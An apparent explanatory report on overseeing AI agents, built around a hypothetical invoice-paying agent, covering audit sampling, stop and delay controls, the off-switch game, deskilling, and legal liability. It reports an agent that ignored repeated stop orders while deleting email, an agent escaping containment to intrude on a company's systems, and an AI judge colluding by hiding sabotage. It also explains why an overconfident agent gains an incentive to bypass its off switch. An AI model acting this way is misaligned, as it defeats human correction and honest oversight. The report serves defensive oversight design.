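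Even an accurate, complete record of each payment might not reveal that an agent handles some kinds of work worse than others. Suppose the invoice agent delays 8% of bills from small suppliers and 2% of similar bills from large ones. Each delay could look like ordinary caution, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared the two groups. The firm should compare groups like these from time to time and find out why any large gap exists.

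### Checking the work afterwards, during and before

A correct result can also hide a bad method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe their fieldwork in a biology laboratory that was testing programming agents. In one task, an agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer was close enough to pass, but when the scientists checked its steps, they found that it had used one fly's data for the whole group and that this fly's speed happened to be near the average.

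An invoice agent could pay a courier correctly for months by copying the amount from the previous bill, then pay the wrong amount when the courier raises its prices. To catch this, an auditor needs to know which document each amount came from.

Finding that information in a full log can be slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They consider a shorter explanation written by the agent a poor substitute for the log, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. In the invoice agent's payment list, clicking the $420 could open the line of the courier's bill that it came from.

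Monitoring an agent live leaves even less time to read. The laboratory's lead researcher checked the analysis with a simple graph of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The graph couldn't catch every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that mixed them up could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looked normal.

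The same kind of slip in a payment list could give each supplier the amount meant for the next one. The total would still match the bills, so a bookkeeper who checked only the total would miss the error. Software should compare each supplier's payment with that supplier's bill.

People can also steer an agent before it starts. The scientists disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions. Short instructions left the agent to choose its own method, but detailed ones might have given away the solution they were testing it on. The invoice firm isn't testing its agent, so it should state any method that matters. It should also keep old versions of its instructions so that a reviewer in June can see what the agent was told in January.

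Passi and Singh studied one laboratory in depth, so their cases illustrate problems without showing how common those problems are. They advise organisations to secure access to logs, independent review and clear retention periods before adopting an agent. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, the invoice firm may have little time left to investigate when the courier phones after two weeks. The firm should arrange to export the logs or choose another vendor.

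### Auditing a random sample of payments

With good records, the firm can estimate the agent's error rate without checking every payment. Someone other than the agent picks payments at random and compares each with the original documents. The list of payments should come from the bank, since the agent's own list might leave some out.

If the agent gets a fraction p of its payments wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen payments contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the smallest sample that brings this chance below 5% is 299 payments, for which it is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%.

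If the auditor finds no errors in 299 payments, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were 1% or higher, fewer than one in twenty such samples would be free of errors.

Spread over a year, the audit requires checking about 25 payments a month. At fifteen minutes each, the full sample takes about 75 hours. If the auditor finds one error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. A firm that wants to allow for one error and still show an error rate below 1% has to plan to check 473 payments.

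The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, a clean sample of 299 supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below 2%. If the vendor replaces the model in June, earlier payments are weak evidence about the new one, so the firm should start a new sample.

An error rate below 1% may still be too high. The firm makes 12,000 payments a year, so up to about 120 could be wrong. If each error cost $40, 120 errors would cost the firm $4,800, but the sample doesn't show how large a single loss could be.

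Suppose the agent makes only one mistake in a year's 12,000 payments and sends $20,000 to a fraudster. A random sample of 299 payments has about a 2.5% chance of including that one, so the audit will almost certainly find nothing. It will correctly conclude that the error rate is below 1%, since one error in 12,000 is far below that. To have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the auditor would have to check 11,400 payments, and by then the money might be impossible to recover.

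The auditor can improve the odds by choosing dollars at random instead of payments, which makes a $20,000 payment fifty times as likely to be picked as a $400 one. But discovery still depends on chance and comes after the money has gone. The firm should use the sample for routine bills and check every payment to a changed account before the money leaves the bank.

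## Keeping the ability to stop, undo and take over

Some bad payments will get past every check, and an agent can also start doing something nobody planned for. The owner then has to stop the agent, reverse what it has done and get someone to finish the work by hand.

### How an agent cleared out an inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had worked well in a test inbox for weeks. Yue then gave it her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

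The real inbox was so big that the harness had to compact the agent's record. Yue thinks the instruction to wait was lost then, which fits Anthropic's warning that compaction can drop early instructions. The agent began moving old email to the trash.

Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she killed the programs there. When she asked about it afterwards, the agent replied that she had a right to be upset and that it would make her rule permanent.

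Goldman's claim that the agent deleted the entire inbox may be overstated, since one command in the screenshot spared recent messages and those on a list to keep. Gmail also normally keeps trashed email for 30 days, so it can be restored. A bank transfer to the wrong account has no equivalent recovery period.

Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent three new messages telling it to stop. OpenClaw's software recognised a stop command only if it exactly matched a phrase on a list, which is the most likely reason the agent continued. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) show that a version dated 24 February, the day after her posts, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. The notes don't mention Yue, but the timing and wording suggest a connection. If her messages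 matched nothing on the list, they went to the model as ordinary conversation, and the agent would stop only if the model read them and complied.

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages as stop phrases. But a phrase still has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my email" might not count. By default, the software passes any other message into the running task the next time it calls the model. Users have to ask the agent to end any program it has left running in the background.

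Yue had no second way to stop the agent from her phone. A control that cut off its access to the mailbox would have worked even if the agent ignored her messages. There was also no delay before the agent's removals took effect, so she lost more email with each minute she spent typing. The weeks of testing hadn't revealed either problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction and the agent had apparently never needed an emergency stop.

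The invoice firm should therefore put its stop control in the payment tool, where pressing "hold" blocks every payment without involving the agent. The owner should also be able to cancel the agent's bank login from a phone, in case the payment tool fails. Both controls must also cover any sub-agents.

### Whether watching an agent is real control

Many people supervise agents by watching and stepping in, as Yue tried to do. The best baseline comes from Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, in which users with about ten Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns. More experienced users interrupted it in around 9%, even though they also let it run without manual approval about twice as often.

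Anthropic argues that oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. This is reasonable up to a point, since approving every action works badly.

An interruption rate doesn't show how much harm people prevent. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction however closely they watched.

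Other figures in the study are less encouraging. On Anthropic's platform for outside developers, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent may have needed less help, since its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, but people may also have been paying less attention.

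Agents sometimes stop on their own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but it would not have helped Yue, whose agent seems to have had no record that it was supposed to wait.

Anthropic's later figures cover approval but not interruption. Many people no longer see approval prompts, and for them interrupting may be the main control left.

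Speed is the main difficulty. Claude Code's median turn lasts 45 seconds, and it takes an average of ten actions per instruction. These figures come from separate samples, but together they suggest very roughly one action every five seconds. An invoice agent that paid bills at that rate would finish a normal day's fifty in just over four minutes. It could make 36 payments in the three minutes Yue spent sending messages before she ran to her computer.

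The owner may also be doing something else. Goldman describes early users who check logs and outputs at all hours, including one who left a party to get back to his agents. Few bookkeepers would agree to watch an agent at all hours, and one who did would still see payments go through too quickly to check any of them against a bill.

### Adding a delay

A delay gives people time to step in. Suppose the payment tool queues every payment for two hours before sending it to the bank. If the agent runs at 9 am, nothing leaves the account until 11. Someone who notices a problem at 10:30 can cancel the whole batch, even though the agent finished at 9:04.

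In general, if payments go through without a delay, the number a person is too late to stop is the agent's payment rate multiplied by the time the person needs to notice a problem and stop the agent. Any delay is subtracted from that time. If the agent makes one payment every five seconds and the person needs ten minutes, up to 120 payments go through with no delay, and none with a two-hour delay. Halving the person's reaction time to five minutes helps much less than the delay, because up to 60 payments still go through, which is more than the firm makes in a day.

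The delay makes almost no difference to a bill due on Friday. It matters when a supplier won't release parts until the money arrives, but the bookkeeper could check that payment and send it early. The delay doesn't help with errors that nobody notices until a supplier complains two weeks later. It also works only if somebody looks at the queue, so the software should send the owner a summary at 9:05 and hold all payments if the total or the number of new accounts is unusual.

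Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause new errors. The agent may have submitted a payment without recording it, so a restarted agent or a hurried bookkeeper might send it again. A payment tool that accepts each invoice number only once will block the duplicate, but not if the bookkeeper pays by hand on the bank's website. Before anyone resumes, they need the bank's own list of payments made, a list of payments still in the queue and a list of bills that nobody has handled. The bookkeeper should also have the phone number for the bank's fraud department ready.

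### Why an agent might let a person stop it

A stop control outside the agent works as long as the agent can't get around it. An agent that can run commands on a computer might be able to disable the control, so it also matters whether the agent has a reason to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. A machine with a fixed goal therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

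Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed how uncertainty could remove this incentive. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

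Suppose the invoice agent could pay a large bill early to get a discount. There is a 0.7 chance that this is worth +10 to the owner, and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −20 because the owner needs the cash for wages. Doing nothing is worth 0. Only the owner knows which case applies.

| Agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Do nothing | | 0 |
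| Wait for a perfect overseer | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Wait for someone who stops 13.6% of bad actions and no good ones | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.864 × 20 | 1.8 |
| Wait for someone who stops 13.6% of all actions at random | 0.864 × 1 | 0.9 |

A perfect overseer stops the payment only when it is bad, so the agent keeps the gain and avoids the loss. Waiting for the overseer's decision is worth six more than paying at once. An agent that cares only about the owner's interests would therefore leave the off switch alone.

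Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write this incentive as Δ, the value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is what the action is worth to the person, π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action of that value, and E is the average over everything the agent thinks possible. They prove that if the person decides perfectly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the person's decision gives the agent information it lacks, as the answer to a useful question would.

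With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts, Δ falls from 6 to about 0.8. It stays positive only because this overseer never stops a good payment. If the overseer stopped more than about 12% of good payments, the agent would do better to pay without asking. The same would be true if waiting reduced the payoff by more than 0.8, perhaps because the discount shrinks while the owner thinks.

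Certainty also removes the incentive. If the agent is sure that the payment is worth +10, a perfect overseer adds nothing, and one who stops 3% of good payments reduces the value of waiting to 9.7, which gives the agent a reason to disable the switch. An overconfident agent has the same reason. Suppose it puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.7. By its own estimate, paying at once is worth 9.7, while waiting for an overseer who stops 13.6% of bad payments and 3% of good ones is worth about 9.4. This is a practical worry because researchers have repeatedly found that agents overestimate how likely they are to be right.

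Ignoring the person can sometimes be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. But if an agent bypasses people whenever it judges them unreliable, its safety depends on that judgement being right.

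Developers can't solve this by making agents as unsure as possible about what their principals want, because an agent with no idea can't choose anything useful to propose. In the model, this loss of usefulness grows as the number of possible actions increases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

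The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an agent has code for deleting a user's files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the operating system, but not both. Only the agent knows which version the code works on, and only the user knows which version the computer has.

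| Computer's version | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a value of 0. If the agent always asks, a sensible user with the old version refuses, because the average result would be −1, and a sensible user with the new version agrees, because the average is +2. Always asking therefore has an expected value of 1. The pair can raise this to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking, since the worst result is mild, and asks only about new code.

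So an agent can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares. The user can't easily tell whether the agent has such a reason or is making a mistake. Garber and colleagues show that this reason disappears if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, because the person can then decide at least as well as the agent could. Giving the person only some more information or allowing a little communication is less dependable, and in some cases makes the agent defer less.

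The biggest gap is between real agents and the game's robot, which calculates expected values and cares only about the person's interests. Developers train a language model on text and then on feedback about its behaviour, and nothing guarantees that it will reason this way. It might stop when told because training rewarded obedience, or carry on because training rewarded finishing tasks. The game also assumes that the switch works unless the robot disables it. Yue's messages probably never worked as a switch, so her agent didn't need to disable anything. The game is a good argument for building agents that are unsure of their goals and treat an order to stop as evidence of a mistake, but it gives the invoice firm no reason to rely on an agent's cooperation today.

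### Whether anyone can still do the work

Once the agent has stopped, a person has to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they can't automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

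Bainbridge argued that automation undermines people's ability both to monitor a process and to take it over. Research on vigilance suggested that people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost much of their skill. Yet operators tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal. They also need time to work out what state the process is in before they can do anything useful.

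She also noticed that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. The same could happen at the invoice firm. The current bookkeeper processed invoices for years before the firm had the agent and knows which suppliers send credit notes separately. A replacement hired in 2028 may never have paid a bill without the agent. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

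The best-known recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

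The study doesn't prove that the AI made the doctors worse. Examinations weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, and other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the highlighting was off, which might be easier to reverse. They also kept doing the examinations themselves while the AI highlighted things for them. An agent that does the whole job leaves a person with less practice, so it could reduce skill more, but the study didn't test that.

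Evidence from programming suggests that expertise matters most when work goes wrong. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, some sessions hit trouble, such as an error or a failed test. Users who seemed to be experts in the task reached a verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of them, while everyone else did so in 5–7%. The comparison adjusts for the kind of task and its value. But the same AI rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from each transcript, and someone who rescues a session may look more expert because of it.

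Novices achieved at least partial success in 60% of troubled sessions, and intermediate users in about 80%. Experts did little better than intermediates. If bookkeeping is similar, the firm needs someone with a solid working knowledge of how to pay a bill, but it doesn't need to preserve every skill the bookkeeper had before the agent came.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest preserving such knowledge by sometimes giving people tasks that the AI could do. They accept that this is slightly inefficient, but they worry about a future in which people can still delegate but can no longer judge the results. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible.

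For practice, the bookkeeper at the invoice firm could process 20 of the month's 1,000 bills from start to finish without seeing the agent's version. At ten minutes each, this takes three hours and twenty minutes and costs $120. Half could be ordinary bills, to keep up speed, and half awkward ones with missing orders or separate credit notes. The agent can process the same bills in the background with its payments blocked, so the firm can compare the results at no extra cost. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, so the owner should adjust the number of bills based on how well the bookkeeper copes when the agent is off.

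### A drill for the invoice firm

The firm can test this by rehearsing a failure every three months and after any major update. It should use a copy of the agent connected to a test account, and send one-dollar payments to another account the firm owns. There should be enough invoices to make the harness compact its record, because Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger this. The bookkeeper should know which week the drill will happen, but not exactly when. The pass marks below are a starting point.

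| Stage | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone plants payments to a wrong account in the queue | The bookkeeper spots them before the two-hour delay ends |
| Stop | The owner, out of the office with only a phone, presses "hold" | No payment leaves in the next hour |
| Stop by another route | The "hold" button is out of action, so the owner cancels the agent's bank login | The bank refuses the agent's next request within five minutes |
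| Undo | The bookkeeper cancels the queued payments and lists what the agent has and hasn't paid | The list matches the bank's record |
| Take over | The bookkeeper pays the ten most urgent bills from the original documents | All ten are correct within two hours |

During both tests of stopping, the agent should keep submitting payments and nobody should send it a message, so that the firm tests whether its own controls work without the agent's cooperation. The owner should also test a plain "stop" message separately, because it is the quickest option when it works.

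The bookkeeper must be free to press "hold" without asking the owner first. Suppose a false alarm costs $18, for half an hour of the bookkeeper's time, while a real failure would lose $1,000. Pressing the button is worthwhile if the chance of a real failure is above 1.8%. If the failure could use up the whole $10,000 daily cap, the threshold is below 0.2%. If the owner complains about false alarms, the bookkeeper will learn to wait for proof, and the payments may go out in the meantime.

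After a real stop, the agent should stay off until someone has found the cause and the owner has decided to restart it. The owner should put the relevant rule in the standing instructions or, better, in the payment tool, because the agent's promise to remember it next time isn't enough. The owner should then use the test account to repeat the situation that caused the failure.

The owner can also use a failed drill to decide what to change. If the bookkeeper notices the planted payments too late, the firm can lengthen the delay or shorten the morning summary. If the bookkeeper can't pay ten bills correctly by hand, the firm should raise the number of practice bills from 20 a month to perhaps 60, and wait to give the agent more authority until the bookkeeper passes.

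## Settling who answers for what the agent does

Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice firm in a supplier's name and gives a new account number. The agent prepares a payment of $1,240 to that account, and the payment tool holds it for approval. The approval prompt shows only the supplier's name and the amount, so the bookkeeper approves the payment along with the day's other bills. The bank can't get the money back, and the supplier still wants to be paid.

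Good records will show how this happened, but someone still has to decide who bears the loss and who, if anyone, deserves blame. These may be different parties. For example, an employer often has to pay for damage an employee causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

### Whether anyone is responsible

People usually hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could control it and had some idea of what it would do. A manufacturer answers for faulty brakes and a driver for speeding. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and users of machines that learn don't meet these conditions, because neither can predict the machines' behaviour. He concluded that society has to give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they do.

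*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents. Developers, deployers and users each have only partial control over an agent, and the agent isn't a legal person, so it could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. Shapira and colleagues ran into a milder version of the problem when one of their agents reset its email program at the request of someone who wasn't the agent's owner. They left open whether the owner, the person who asked or the organisation that deployed the agent should answer for it.

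Responsibility is hard to settle partly because the word has several meanings. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harm caused by groups of agents, lists four gaps: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. At the invoice firm, these correspond roughly to who deserves blame for the lost $1,240, who owes the supplier an explanation, who has to answer to a court or regulator, and whose job it is to prevent the next loss. The owner can close the last gap by giving someone that job and the means to do it, but blame is harder to assign.

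*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the replies to Matthias into camps. Fatalists think nobody can close the gap, while deflationists think existing institutions can handle it. Others look for a middle way, such as vicarious responsibility, in which someone takes on responsibility for harm they didn't directly cause, as when a parent pays for a window their child broke.

For the invoice firm, the deflationists have the better case. The owner can estimate how many payments will go wrong, though not which ones. If the agent gets 0.5% of its 12,000 yearly payments wrong, an owner who knows this and keeps it running has accepted about 60 errors a year. That seems enough to make the owner responsible for them, even though each one comes as a surprise.

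The argument is weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. The firm and the agent's vendor can still agree beforehand who will pay for unexpected harm, because compensation doesn't require blame. That may be enough for a loss of $1,240. But after a death, the victim's family may also want someone punished, and a contract can't make anyone deserve punishment.

### How the nearest person ends up with the blame

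Assigning responsibility in advance can make things worse if the person responsible has no control over the agent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made mistakes, but a light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots, who had little practice flying manually at that altitude, lost control.

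Like the light at Three Mile Island, the bookkeeper's approval prompt gave too little information. It showed that the agent meant to pay the supplier, but not whether the account belonged to the supplier. But the log contains the bookkeeper's approval, so anyone who reads only the log will probably blame the bookkeeper.

The owner can check whether this is fair using the results of planted errors. If the bookkeeper missed 12 of 20 planted account changes under the same conditions, the way the firm set up the job made missing a real one likely, and the owner should answer for that. A high catch rate shouldn't count against the bookkeeper in the same way, because the owner promised to keep these tests out of performance reviews and even a careful person misses some errors.

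### Why the firm can't discipline the agent

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that treating an agent like a careless employee can't work. People who misuse their authority risk their jobs, their reputations or even prison, and knowing this influences them before they act. Engineers can retrain an agent, restrict it or switch it off, but it has no career to protect when it chooses an action. DeBardeleben calls this difference "accountability asymmetry".

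Suppose the bookkeeper could save ten minutes, worth $6, by not phoning a supplier about a changed account. If skipping the call carries a 1% chance of dismissal, and losing the job would cost the bookkeeper $20,000, the shortcut has an expected cost of $200. Most people would feel the risk without doing the sum. An agent that skips the same check doesn't face that cost, though it may still do the check because of its training or because software forces it to.

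DeBardeleben's main example is an OpenAI security test in July 2026. An agent escaped its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying the model "went rogue", because the agent was still pursuing its assigned task and the phrase draws attention away from the people who made those choices.

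DeBardeleben partly accepts the obvious reply that nobody disciplines an autopilot either and that making the company liable is enough, but points out that liability mostly takes effect after the harm. The threat of a lawsuit protects a supplier only if it leads the firm to add a safeguard that stops the bad payment, such as a check on account numbers.

Future agents might care about their own survival or reputation, in which case penalties could deter them. DeBardeleben doubts that developers should try to build agents that care about these things, because such an agent might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off.

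The paper instead recommends that the process proposing an action not be its only approver and auditor. A second AI model isn't always an independent check. DeBardeleben cites an Anthropic simulation in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection chose not to report the sabotage.

Sanctions are only part of what keeps human delegates honest, though. Experiments on delegation have found that many people refuse to cheat even when they would profit and nobody would punish them.

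### How delegating affects the delegator's honesty

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied both the people who give instructions and the people or machines that receive them. In the first study, 597 participants privately watched ten die rolls and were paid one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown.

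The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. Among those who delegated, some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it shows 2, report 2". Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

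| Method | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a broad goal | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were similar. Köbis and colleagues think a broad goal makes cheating easier because people can profit without spelling out the lie. Someone writing rules, by contrast, has to state that a two should become a six.

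Setting a dial also takes less effort than writing six rules, and a participant who chose a middle setting might not have thought of it as lying. But the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers the machines would report. The sums were tiny, so the percentages may not apply to a business, where cheating pays more but also brings a greater risk of punishment.

In a third study, 390 people wrote plain-language instructions for human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. But across this study and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of such instructions,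 even though they earned more for complying.

These people had no job to lose by cheating, so something other than the threat of sanctions restrained them. Developers can try to train a similar reluctance into models, which would narrow this difference without giving an agent anything to lose. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Warnings reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction. A general reminder about honesty worked less well.

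This is another reason for the invoice firm to give its agent specific instructions. An owner who tells it to "keep as much cash in the account as possible until June" hasn't ordered it to pay suppliers late or dispute valid bills, but benefits if it does. The owner should answer for both, because they are foreseeable ways of meeting the goal. Instructing the agent to pay every valid bill by its due date makes it harder for the owner to cheat without admitting it.

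### What agency law offers

Courts have centuries of experience with people who act for others, such as lawyers and brokers. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks how much of agency law, the rules for such relationships, could apply to AI. The paper relies mainly on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. Several of the Restatement's rules suit the invoice agent well, though each is difficult to apply to software.

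| Rule for human agents | At the invoice firm | Difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within your authority and interpret instructions reasonably | Don't treat "clear the unpaid invoices" as permission to pay a disputed bill | The agent may misjudge what is reasonable |
| Tell the principal what they would want to know | Report that a supplier's account has changed | It is hard to establish what an AI model "knows" |
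| Be loyal to the principal | Don't favour suppliers that pay the agent's vendor | A company with its own interests built the agent |
| Appoint sub-agents only with consent or in an emergency, and answer for them | Don't create sub-agents unless the owner allows it | The lead agent can't compensate anyone for their mistakes |

The duty of loyalty is useful because nobody can list every possible conflict of interest. It prohibits a human agent from profiting secretly from the principal's business, helping the other side of a deal, or using confidential information for someone else's benefit. Kolt notes that there was only limited evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests, but that they can still fail to serve the user's. Kolt also discusses presuming that an AI agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions serve the user.

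Other parts of agency law don't transfer to AI agents. An agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and both must be people or bodies with legal capacity, such as companies. Software can't consent, so under this definition the invoice agent isn't legally an agent. A broker who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the client, but the invoice agent has no assets to pay with. Profit shares and fines work on human agents because people want money, but Kolt argues that such incentives don't carry over to AI systems.

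This doesn't release the firm from agreements that its agent makes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. A firm that lets its agent accept a supplier's offer of a discount for early payment may be bound by the deal. Agency law is therefore more useful for deciding how an agent should behave than for deciding who should pay when it misbehaves.

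### What courts and lawmakers have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an early example of a company trying to avoid responsibility for its AI. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36, and the airline later refused the reduction.

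Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. Moffatt won C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

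The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It didn't rule that a company is liable for every mistake an AI makes, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent can spend money. But a firm that blamed its payment agent as if it were an outsider would probably lose too.

In California, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, passed as AB 316, is *Civil Code section 1714.46* and took effect on 1 January 2026. It responds to a problem described in an analysis for the California Legislature, which explains that defendants can sometimes avoid liability when harm has an independent cause, and that an AI's decisions may not trace directly to human oversight.

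Under the law, a developer can still argue that its product didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the user was partly at fault. The person suing still has to prove a claim, because the law removes one defence without creating a new duty to pay. It also doesn't divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

The most prominent 2026 ruling on an agent that transacts for users concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can browse and buy from a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March a district court granted a preliminary injunction against the assistant's access. The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that in September the court left its ruling in place.

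Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's systems. The opinion, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), calls the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the assistant itself couldn't be the one accessing them.

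The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. The court considered only whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws. It left open claims based on negligence or contract, and said the result might differ if an agent's developer had more control or communicated directly with the website.

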